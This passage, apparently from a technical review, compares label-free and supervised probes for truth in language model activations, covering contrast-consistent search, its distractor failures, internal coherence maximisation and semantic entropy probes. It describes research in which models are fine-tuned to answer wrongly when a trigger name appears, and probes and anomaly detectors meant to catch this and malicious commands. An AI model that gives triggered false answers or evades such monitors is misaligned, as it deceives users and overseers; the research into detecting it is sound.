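Researchers still have to pick the second component. If they choose by accuracy on the labelled training data, they will pick the first, which scores 95% there, compared with 84% for the second. The misleading labels then cause the error during selection instead of during fitting. To choose correctly, researchers need a few labels from the setting where the component will be used, or some way to recognise the cue.

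Contrast pairs avoid the problem if the two versions of an input have opposite values of the target and the same value of the cue. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the cue and leaves 2y·v plus noise, so the first principal component of the differences is the target's direction, v. This works even if every pair comes from the training data with its 95% agreement. But a supervised difference in means on the same pairs finds v equally well, so the gain comes from cancelling the cue, not from the absence of labels. Pairing can't remove a cue that changes along with the target within each pair.

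### When unlabelled data provably help

The theory of semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled data, gives more general conditions under which the unlabelled data helps. Most of the results assume that both kinds of data come from the same distribution, so they apply when labels are scarce but not when cues are misleading.

The most favourable results assume that the form of the data is known. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, recount a theorem by Castelli and Cover about a mixture of two classes. The learner knows the distribution of each class, but not which one is positive or how common each is. With u unlabelled and l labelled examples, the error above the best possible is of order

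1/u + e^(−Dl),

where D is larger the less the classes overlap. The unlabelled examples determine the mixture, and the labels only have to name its parts, which takes very few of them. For the two classes in the first worked example, D is ½, so the second term falls below 1% with ten labels.

Sinha and Belkin then consider the case where the assumed form is slightly wrong. The error at first falls exponentially with the number of labels, l, as before, but only down to a level proportional to the mismatch between the assumed and true distributions. Past that point, more unlabelled data can't reduce the error, and more labels reduce it much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√l. A label-free direction that is roughly right may therefore beat a probe trained on few labels but lose to one trained on many.

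Unlabelled data helps much less without an assumption that links the labels to the shape of the data. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál gave the learner perfect knowledge of the unlabelled distribution, which is more than any finite sample could provide. They proved that for simple classifiers on a line, such as a single threshold, this knowledge reduces the number of labels needed in the worst case by at most a constant factor, such as 2, when the distribution is smooth. They conjectured that something similar holds for all classifiers.

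They also showed that a plausible assumption behind many methods, that the boundary between classes lies where data are sparse, can be wrong. If the two classes follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 2, the best boundary is at 1, where the combined data are densest. The two classes in the first worked example are exactly this far apart along v, so a method that looks for a gap between clusters would fail because there is no gap. PCA succeeds on that example because the classes still add variance along v.

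The conjecture was partly right. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2019) surveys the later work, whose results depend on the VC dimension of a class of classifiers. This is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If it is finite and some classifier in the class makes no errors, knowing the unlabelled distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of roughly the VC dimension, apart from a logarithmic term and some slack in the accuracy. For some classes the reduction is that large. Linear classifiers on 4,096 numbers have a VC dimension of 4,097, so "a constant factor" could in principle mean thousands of times fewer labels.

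The conjecture is false when the VC dimension is infinite. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) constructs a problem that no supervised learner can solve with any fixed number of labels, although a learner with enough unlabelled data can. Mey and Loog give a more intuitive example, in which all inputs lie on a closed curve of unknown shape and each class occupies one stretch of it. Unlabelled data reveal the curve, so the labels are needed only to locate the two points where the class changes. A learner that doesn't know the curve has to allow for every possible shape. Researchers who use label-free interpretability methods hope for the same situation, where a structure is complicated to learn from labels but easy to see in the activations. However, Mey and Loog also report a proof that, for a broad family of classifiers, no semi-supervised method is guaranteed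 never to do worse than its supervised counterpart.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives a rule for when unlabelled examples can help predict labels. It assumes that the process that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how the cause is distributed. Under this assumption, if the input causes the label, the distribution of inputs carries no information about how labels depend on inputs, so unlabelled examples don't help. They may help if the label causes the input, as in handwritten digit recognition, where the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image.

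Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against published experiments. In a comparison on 26 datasets, classifiers that also trained on their own guesses for unlabelled examples did better on several of the datasets where the label was a cause of the input or shared a cause with it, but not significantly better on any of the three where the input was the cause. For predicting numbers instead of classes, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets of the first kind (p = 0.016, the lowest value the test can give with seven datasets), but gave no significant improvement on nine of the second kind (p = 0.65). The samples are small, and the researchers categorised the datasets by judgement. A later review, *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), reports similar results for language processing.

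The rule's answer for activations would depend on the target. The language of a text influences the activations, so the target is the cause and unlabelled activations may help to detect it. Whether the model is about to refuse a request is an effect of the activations, so unlabelled activations should help less. The rule is less well justified in the second case, because training adapted the model's later layers to the activations they receive, so the process that turns activations into a refusal is unlikely to be independent of its inputs.

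## Unsupervised truth probes against supervised ones

Truth is a natural target for a label-free probe because people can't reliably label statements whose truth they don't know. A supervised probe trained on their labels may learn to detect what people believe instead of what is true. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with contrast-consistent search, which replaces labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

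### How contrast-consistent search works

The method takes questions with two possible answers and turns each into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run the model on both versions and record the activation at the last token, labeled h⁺ for "yes" and h⁻ for "no".

The two activations differ because one follows "Yes" and the other "No", and also because one statement is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the words themselves, the researchers subtract each group's average:

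h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺

h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation over all the "yes" versions in the training set, and μ⁻ is the average over all the "no" versions.

A linear probe then turns each result into a probability p that the statement is true, with the same formula as logistic regression. Gradient descent adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

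The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. To answer the question, the researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 here. As with PCA, training doesn't determine the probe's sign, which is whether a high output means true or false.

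Burns and colleagues also tried PCA on the differences h̃⁺ − h̃⁻, classifying each question by which side of zero it fell on along the first component. This has more in common with contrast-consistent search than it may seem. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, write X and Y for the positions of h̃⁺ and h̃⁻ along some direction. Both have an average of zero after the subtraction, so the variance of the difference is

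Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. So a direction along which the differences vary a lot will also tend to have a low contrast-consistent loss.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested these methods on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They mainly compared the methods with zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the question without examples. They also tried a calibrated version of this prompting, which shifts the threshold so that each answer comes up half the time, as it should in balanced datasets. The table shows averages over five models.

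| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot prompting | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

The label-free probes beat prompting but not supervised probes. Logistic regression, trained on the same contrast pairs with labels, outperformed them on all five models by 7.6 to 17.7 points. Burns and colleagues treated logistic regression as a ceiling and claimed only that a probe could recover answers without labels.

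They also tested whether the probe depends on what the model is about to output. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt, which reduced the calibrated zero-shot accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the wrong answers didn't affect most of the other models, and a prefix of correct answers had similar effects. The prefix may have lowered accuracy simply because it was an unusual input. The result also depended on which activations the probe read. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the prompt, and a decoder, which writes the answer. With decoder activations, the probe's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as zero-shot accuracy did.

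The probes carried over between tasks. Those fitted on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, slightly better than probes fitted and tested on the same dataset. A direction that works for both product reviews and general questions probably doesn't depend on one dataset's wording, but it could still track something that only correlates with truth across the datasets.

### Other features satisfy the same loss

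Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe for any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the logical rule, whether or not the property has anything to do with truth. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so both losses in contrast-consistent search are at their minimum of zero, even though the probe only detects whether the number of letters is even.

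A second theorem states that, for any probe and any other way of classifying the questions, there is a probe that gives that classification and has exactly the same loss. The new probe replaces p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ wherever the first probe disagrees with the chosen classification. The theorem assumes that the confidence term treats true and false symmetrically, which the original version of the term does not.

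These theorems prove only that such probes exist. They don't show that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. Requiring the probe to be linear may rule out few labellings of the training data, since some linear probe can fit almost any labelling when there are fewer statements than numbers in an activation. The probe that training finds therefore depends mostly on which features are salient, and that has to be tested by experiment.

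In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to about 50% for contrast-consistent search, PCA and k-means, a clustering method. PCA and k-means instead accurately separated the prompts by the added word, as did many of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed from one another only in their random starting values.

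A more realistic version inserted someone's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees, and added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The label-free probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may be detecting only whether the word at the end of the prompt matches the word Alice used. For a model with instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions), they had to repeat the opinion several times to get an equally clear result.

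In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always getting companies wrong because she disliked capitalism, but it never stated her view of the text in question. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer for companies, while remaining fairly accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly still gave the right answer. Laurito and colleagues tried a similar experiment on three other models and could not reproduce the failure, so it may be specific to the model or the setup.

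Logistic regression worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. This is expected because they assigned the words and opinions at random, so labels for sentiment identify the feature that matters. A labelled training set in which Alice was usually right would have been a harder test for the supervised probe.

Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns the reply that a model has only a few truth-like features, so researchers could find them all and identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge. They doubt this because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Any of these sets of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own. However, they don't claim that supervision solves the problem, since there is no established way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what people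 think it knows.

### Whether the pairs or the loss do the work

A separate objection is that the loss used in contrast-consistent search may contribute little. As Farquhar and colleagues recount, Emmons pointed out that PCA on contrast pairs is nearly as accurate, which suggests that most of the accuracy comes from the pairs rather than the loss. By the averages in the table above, PCA achieves 98% of the accuracy of contrast-consistent search, or 95% of its improvement over guessing. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would.

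Judging by the variance formula, the special loss adds little to what the pairs and PCA provide, because PCA on the differences already favours directions along which the two versions of a statement have opposite positions. They concluded more broadly that the consistency condition does little, on the grounds that PCA doesn't use it.

### Removing distractors by clustering

Laurito and colleagues explain the banana result by supposing that the model represents combinations of features as well as single ones. A probe that detected only "banana" would give p⁺ = p⁻ and have a high consistency loss, because both versions of a prompt end in the same word. But suppose one direction has the value +1 for "positive" with "banana" and for "negative" with "shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. In a banana pair, the positive version has +1 and the negative version −1, and in a shed pair the signs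 are reversed. The values in each pair have opposite signs, as the loss requires, and the sign of their difference depends on which word was added. Subtracting the averages of the positive and negative versions doesn't help, because the values in each group already average zero.

Within the banana pairs alone, though, the difference is always 2, so subtracting the average of those pairs would remove it. Laurito and colleagues therefore propose cluster normalisation, which groups the pairs by the average of their two activations and normalises each cluster separately. Every pair contains one true and one false statement, so truth should cancel out of that average, and the clusters shouldn't separate true answers from false ones. The method needs no labels and no list of the distracting features.

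The table gives their results for Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The last two rows use factual claims designed to mislead models by drawing on common misconceptions.

| Data | Contrast-consistent search | With clustering | PCA on pairs | With clustering | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
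| Claims, plain question | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Claims, with instructions to read literally | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Clustering recovers more than half of the accuracy lost to the random words, but the supervised probe is still far ahead. Clustering barely helps PCA against Alice's opinion. It also doesn't solve the problem of choosing the prompt's wording, which Farquhar and colleagues had also raised. Telling the model to interpret claims literally improves the label-free probes by up to 13 points but leaves logistic regression unchanged. With that instruction, PCA comes within two points of the supervised probe, but a researcher without labels would have no way to know that this prompt was better.

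Later researchers had less success with clustering. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reports no appreciable improvement on maths problems in which a professor had endorsed one of two solutions. This may be because a professor's agreement with a solution is a subtler property than the presence of "banana", so the activations may not cluster around it.

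### Models trained to answer wrongly

Supervised labels could mislead a probe if the model says false things in some situations. If the probe trains only on cases in which the model answers correctly, the truth and the model's answer are the same, and the probe may learn to detect either. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition dataset, for instance, the error is to accept a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high.

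The main test fitted probes on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset, and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap a probe recovers between two reference points:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the average score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, 0.53, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, 0.87. A probe that recovers none of the gap between them predicts the truth no better than the model's answers for Bob do.

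The table compares four methods that used the same contrast pairs. It leaves out one dataset because its easy questions all had the same label, and two others because their floor and ceiling were so close that the ratio is mostly noise. The averages in the last row still include those two.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Difference in means | Contrast-consistent search | PCA on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
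| Hemisphere of a city | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Science questions | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Sentiment | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Implication | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Addition | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Subtraction | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Multiplication | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Modular addition | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Squaring | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
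| Average | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

A label-free probe has the highest score on three of the nine datasets. The lead on sentiment is only 0.01, but PCA leads by 0.05 on addition and 0.07 on science questions. Including three more supervised probes, which read the prompt without an answer attached, doesn't change which datasets the label-free methods win, although one of them narrows PCA's lead on science questions to 0.04. Label-free fitting therefore did better than supervised fitting on the same data in these three cases, but the leads are small, and supervised probes are often far ahead on the other six datasets. Labels on Alice's easy questions were also used to set the sign of the label-free probes.

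Mallen and colleagues conclude that the label-free probes don't benefit directly from being unsupervised, even though they can be fitted on questions that people can't label. When the probes were fitted on all the data, including Bob's hard questions, contrast-consistent search recovered only 0.15 of the gap instead of 0.54, and PCA recovered only 0.36. The added data contain new sources of variation, such as the difference between Alice's and Bob's prompts, which may have interfered with the probes.

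The unsupervised probes did worse when the prompts varied. When each question put to Mistral 7B used one of at least ten differently worded templates, contrast-consistent search recovered −0.01 of the gap and PCA 0.06, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression on the same pairs. Ending every template with the same question, about whether the statement is factually correct, mostly solved the problem. PCA fitted on all the data then recovered 0.67, slightly more than logistic regression at 0.65, though difference in means recovered more than either, at 0.78. The shared ending presumably makes truth a larger part of what varies between the two versions.

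Supervised probes on the later layers sometimes followed the model's output and so gave Bob's wrong answers. The label-free methods, contrast-consistent search and PCA, rarely did this. Their performance on Alice's easy questions was also a good guide to their performance on Bob's hard ones, which was much less true of supervised probes. Supervised probes still won the main comparison, partly because Mallen and colleagues read each probe from an early layer, the first at which it did nearly as well on data like its training data as at its best layer. The label-free methods are therefore less sensitive to a bad choice of layer, but supervised probes do better when the layer is chosen well.

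In the same experiments, Mallen and colleagues built an anomaly detector. They combined a probe's scores from all layers, recorded the usual pattern on Alice's easy questions, and flagged anything far from it. The detector had no examples of Bob, but with supervised truth probes it distinguished his hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The label-free probes gave 0.90 and 0.91, so labels for truth helped even without examples of the bad behaviour.

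### Harder tests in 2026

The original tests of contrast-consistent search used datasets in which truth was prominent, the two answers were equally common and every question had an answer. *Three Concrete Challenges*, published in February 2026, removes these advantages one at a time. Its experiments use Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that were not trained to act as assistants. They compare label-free probes with prompting methods and with the probe trained on number comparisons, an example of easy-to-hard generalisation. No method worked reliably on any of the three challenges.

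To make other features salient, the researchers used school maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, they added to the prompt that a professor had given the answer found in one of the solutions, chosen at random. This is a sycophancy cue, because the model could agree with the professor instead of checking the work. With this cue, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when one solution had unusual punctuation instead, and within 2 when it was in a different tense. The loss seems to depend on how salient the cue is to the model.

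The experiments with public statements used no artificial cues. Each statement came from a fact-checking site and had two uncorrelated labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy, as they should. But they also did so when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, except for ensembles that combined many principal components. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method tracked toxicity at least as well as explicitness. The number-comparison probe failed here too, so the problem isn't limited to methods without labels. A supervised probe can avoid it if it has accuracy labels for statements of the same kind, since these show which of the two features matters.

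Imbalanced training data cause a different problem, which *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* had described earlier. Suppose that "yes" is the right answer to every question. All the "yes" versions are then true and all the "no" versions false, so subtracting each group's average removes truth along with the words. More generally, let a true statement be at +1 and a false one at −1 along the truth direction, and let q be the share of questions whose answer is "yes". The difference between the two versions is 2 with probability q and −2 otherwise, so its variance is

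16q(1 − q).

This is 4 when the data is balanced, 1.44 when 90% of the answers are "yes", 0.16 at 99% and 0 at 100%. In the earlier experiments, performance fell considerably once the split reached 20/80 on film reviews and 10/90 on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another.

By this argument, a training set of only correct or only incorrect solutions should be equally useless. In *Three Concrete Challenges*, contrast-consistent search and PCA performed much worse when fitted on only correct maths solutions. But with only incorrect solutions, both did as well as with balanced data, or better, which the researchers call surprising. The formula assumes that all false statements have the same position along the truth direction. If the model represents some wrong solutions as more obviously wrong than others, variation along that direction would remain after the subtraction. Correct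 solutions might vary less, which would explain the asymmetry, but this is only a guess.

The number-comparison probe avoids the imbalance problem because its training data come from another task, which helps explain why it succeeded in detecting malicious commands with the larger model. With the smaller model, it did worse than the AUROC of 0.75 that contrast-consistent search reached on balanced data. So when malicious examples were rare, as they usually are in monitoring, labels from a much easier task were more useful than unlabelled data from the target task, at least with a large model. However, a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the dataset's safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a detector could improve its score by recognising that model's style.

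The last challenge mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and intermediate ones to the opinions. The researchers measured this as the share of the total variance in scores that comes from variation among the maths scores. The share is 50% if the maths and opinion scores have the same distribution, and it approaches 100% if all the opinions receive the same intermediate score. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method was below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths.

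A low share doesn't always mean overconfidence, because a gap between the average maths and opinion scores also lowers the share. Contrast-consistent search had partly learned to tell the two datasets apart, another case of a method finding a salient feature instead of truth. As an upper limit, the researchers trained a supervised probe with a target of 0.5 for opinions, and it separated the confident cases from the rest. The supervised probe had an advantage in this comparison because its labels showed which questions had no answer.

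The researchers also tried combining the approaches. One method added the contrast-consistent loss to a supervised loss on the number comparisons, and others took a weighted vote among 128 or 256 random probes or principal components. Some of these were less affected by certain cues, but none was reliable. If anything, the setup favoured the label-free probes, because the researchers used labels to choose the sign of those probes and read all the probes from the layer where contrast-consistent search worked best on the unmodified maths problems.

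### How many labels a supervised truth probe needs

Most of these comparisons gave the supervised probe hundreds or thousands of labels. A label-free probe might compare better against one trained on far fewer. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how supervised probes improve with more labels, using pairs of factual statements that differ only in the answer, such as which branch of the armed forces someone served in. From results on seven models, they derived a formula for the expected error. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it gives an AUROC of about 0.51 with 32 labels, 0.68 with 1,000, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with a million. Probes on larger models need fewer labels. A probe on a 72-billion-parameter model gets halfway from guessing to its best score with 240 labels, compared with 8,200 for a half-billion-parameter model.

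Contrast-consistent search needs little data by comparison. Burns and colleagues found that it sometimes did well with a single unlabelled pair, though results varied widely between datasets, and they needed labels to choose the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy. Their result isn't directly comparable with that of Wu and Wei, who deliberately made their statements difficult. They did this because a supervised probe is already close to its best with 32 labels on some public datasets, so a label-free method could do little better. Label-free truth probes are most promising for tasks where a few dozen labels aren't enough but truth is still the most salient difference within each pair. Wu and Wei trained only supervised probes, so their experiments don't show how contrast-consistent search or PCA would do on such a task.

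## Training on labels that the model produces itself

Label-free truth probes have to find truth among everything else that varies within a contrast pair. Another approach is to generate labels automatically and train on them with ordinary supervised learning. The labels can come from the model's own answers or from the way researchers build the data, so nobody has to judge whether an example has the target property.

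### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, label a dataset by searching for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, uses the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. Each example is a claim to be marked true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". For claims x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …, the score is

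U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I.

The sum is called mutual predictability. To compute each term, the researchers put the other labelled claims in the prompt and read off the probability the model gives the label yᵢ. The term I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled "true". The weight α starts at 50, and the researchers sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 if the search is too slow.

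Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Suppose honesty and correct code are both labelled "more harmless", and the model predicts each of the four labels with probability 0.9. The sum is then 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42, and U is −21. If honesty and hacking are labelled "more harmless" instead, the labels follow no single concept. If the model gives each of these labels probability 0.5, the sum is −2.77 and U is −139. Labelling both lying and hacking "more harmless" would also be coherent, but the word "harmless" makes those labels less probable. The method therefore doesn't need labels to choose a sign, unlike contrast-consistent search, which does.

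With n claims there are 2ⁿ possible sets of labels, too many to try, so the search adds labels one at a time:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model considers most probable given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent labels for the two claims involved and keep the best-scoring combination.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
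5. Return to step 2. The search can pick a labelled claim again, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.

Step 3 is necessary because the penalty in the score is weak. At α = 50, one contradiction lowers the score by 2 points (the formula counts each pair twice), no more than it drops when the probability of a single label falls from 0.90 to 0.86. Without any consistency rule, the search on pairs of chatbot responses almost always ended with the same label on every claim. The search depends less on its initial labels than on the consistency rule, since accuracy on a set of questions about common misconceptions fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong.

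The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models on the finished labels, or put the labels in the prompt as examples. The table shows accuracy on held-out claims. "Correct labels" are the ones that come with the benchmark.

| Task | Correct labels | Labels from human annotators | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
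| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Better of two responses (Alpaca) | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | – | 79.7% |

### Human labels and correct labels

Internal coherence maximisation beat training on human labels on Alpaca but did not beat training on correct labels on any task. Each Alpaca training label came from a single annotator, while each test label was the majority vote of four. The supervised baseline was therefore trained on noisier labels than those used to test it.

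The blog posts are a more extreme case, because the five annotators who labelled the 48 training pairs got only 53.8% right. If a share e of labels is wrong at random, each label gives a difference in means (1 − 2e)² as much information as a correct one. If the annotators' mistakes were random, their 48 labels together would therefore give no more information than a third of one correct label. Prompting with these labels did much worse than internal coherence maximisation, as expected. The comparison is still useful because correct labels may be unavailable for tasks that people judge badly, but it only tests bad labels, so it gives no reason to discard good ones.

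The comparison also depends on the number of human labels. Wen and colleagues trained reward models, which score a chatbot's responses, on top of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 unlabelled comparisons, their method outperformed training on 512 human labels by 15.2% on Haiku and 6% on Sonnet. Against training on 5,000 human labels, it did slightly better on Haiku but worse on Sonnet. On two hard test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

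They also used the two kinds of Sonnet reward model to train chat assistants by reinforcement learning. The assistants scored about the same on average. The assistant whose reward model was trained without human labels was better at chat and safety but worse at maths and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were of higher quality.

The TruthfulQA result has a different problem, which Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. The consistency rule came from the correct labels, so the 90.9% is not a label-free result. The dataset has several answers to each question. The rule required two answers to the same question to get the same label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels if not. For a question with five answers, this reduces the possible sets of labels from 32 to two. If the model correctly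 labels one obviously false answer, the rule makes the other four labels correct too. The rules for the other three tasks don't need the correct labels.

### Repeated few-shot labelling

To test which parts of the method are necessary, Shrivastava and colleagues also replaced the search with bootstrapping. The model first labels some training claims without any examples. The researchers put eight of those labels, four "true" and four "false", into the prompt as examples for labelling new claims, then put 128 of the resulting labels into the prompt for the test. Between rounds, they resolve contradictions in favour of the model's most confident answer.

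Bootstrapping recovered 83% to 100% of the gap in accuracy between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Fine-tuning on its labels recovered 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap. Bootstrapping also takes much less compute than internal coherence maximisation. Each time internal coherence maximisation considers a claim, it runs the model once for every claim already labelled, so 256 claims take at least 33,000 runs. That took hours on four high-end chips with a 70-billion-parameter model, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 claims in about 40 minutes.

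Even random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within one point of that achieved by prompts with correct labels. The examples seem to help mainly by showing the model what the task is and how to answer. The labels mattered more on maths solutions, where random ones peaked at about 61%, compared with 68% for correct ones. Matching correct labels is not much of an achievement on a benchmark where random labels do almost as well.

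Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce Wen and colleagues' results with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had covered all 256 claims. Stopping at the peak would have required ground-truth labels to locate it.

The comparison also changes with more data. When the training set grew from the original 2,000 or so examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly ten points, while the simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing and some fell to near chance. Nobody tested internal coherence maximisation at that size. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training sets teach the model something new, while its own labels can only bring out what it already knows. Their datasets were also favourable, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised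 Elicitation* found that bootstrapping, like the label-free probes, performs worse when another feature is more salient than truth.

### Semantic entropy probes

A model's uncertainty about its own answer can also serve as a label. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of the answer changes when the model answers the same question repeatedly. Researchers sample several answers, usually ten, and group those that mean the same, using a second model to check whether each answer implies the other. If a share p of the answers falls in each group, the semantic entropy is

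H = −Σ p log p.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and answers Paris seven times, Rome twice and Naples once. The entropy is then H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers were Paris and 2.30 if they were ten different cities. Answers are grouped by meaning because the seven correct ones may be worded differently. If four were "Paris", two "It's Paris" and one a full sentence, counting each wording separately would raise the entropy to 1.47, although the model is no less sure of the answer.

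Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) did this only for the training questions. They split those questions into high and low entropy, then trained a logistic regression to predict each question's group from the activations on a single answer. Training the probe requires no labels for which answers are correct, and running it adds almost no compute to generating an answer.

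One probe was trained to predict semantic entropy, and another to predict whether each answer was correct. Both used the same kind of classifier and activations, so the labels were the main difference. On new questions from the training datasets, the entropy probe's AUROC for detecting wrong answers was between 2.0 points lower and 2.8 points higher than the correctness probe's, depending on the model and the length of the answers. On datasets that neither probe had seen, the entropy probe scored higher in all six comparisons, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Both probes did worse than measuring semantic entropy directly.

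The entropy probe appears to track uncertainty. When the researchers added to each prompt a passage containing the answer, one model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores also fell, although none of its training prompts included a passage.

### Correctness probes under larger shifts

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) later tested correctness probes much more thoroughly in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, training more than 2,000 of them on data increasingly unlike the test data. Their label-free baseline was the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, which needs no training.

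Their measure, the prediction–rejection ratio, tracks the average quality of the remaining answers as answers are discarded in order of estimated uncertainty. A perfect order scores 1 and a random order scores 0. The table gives results on short-answer questions for the probe that performed best overall, a small neural network that takes activations from a middle layer as input.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
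|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.35 |
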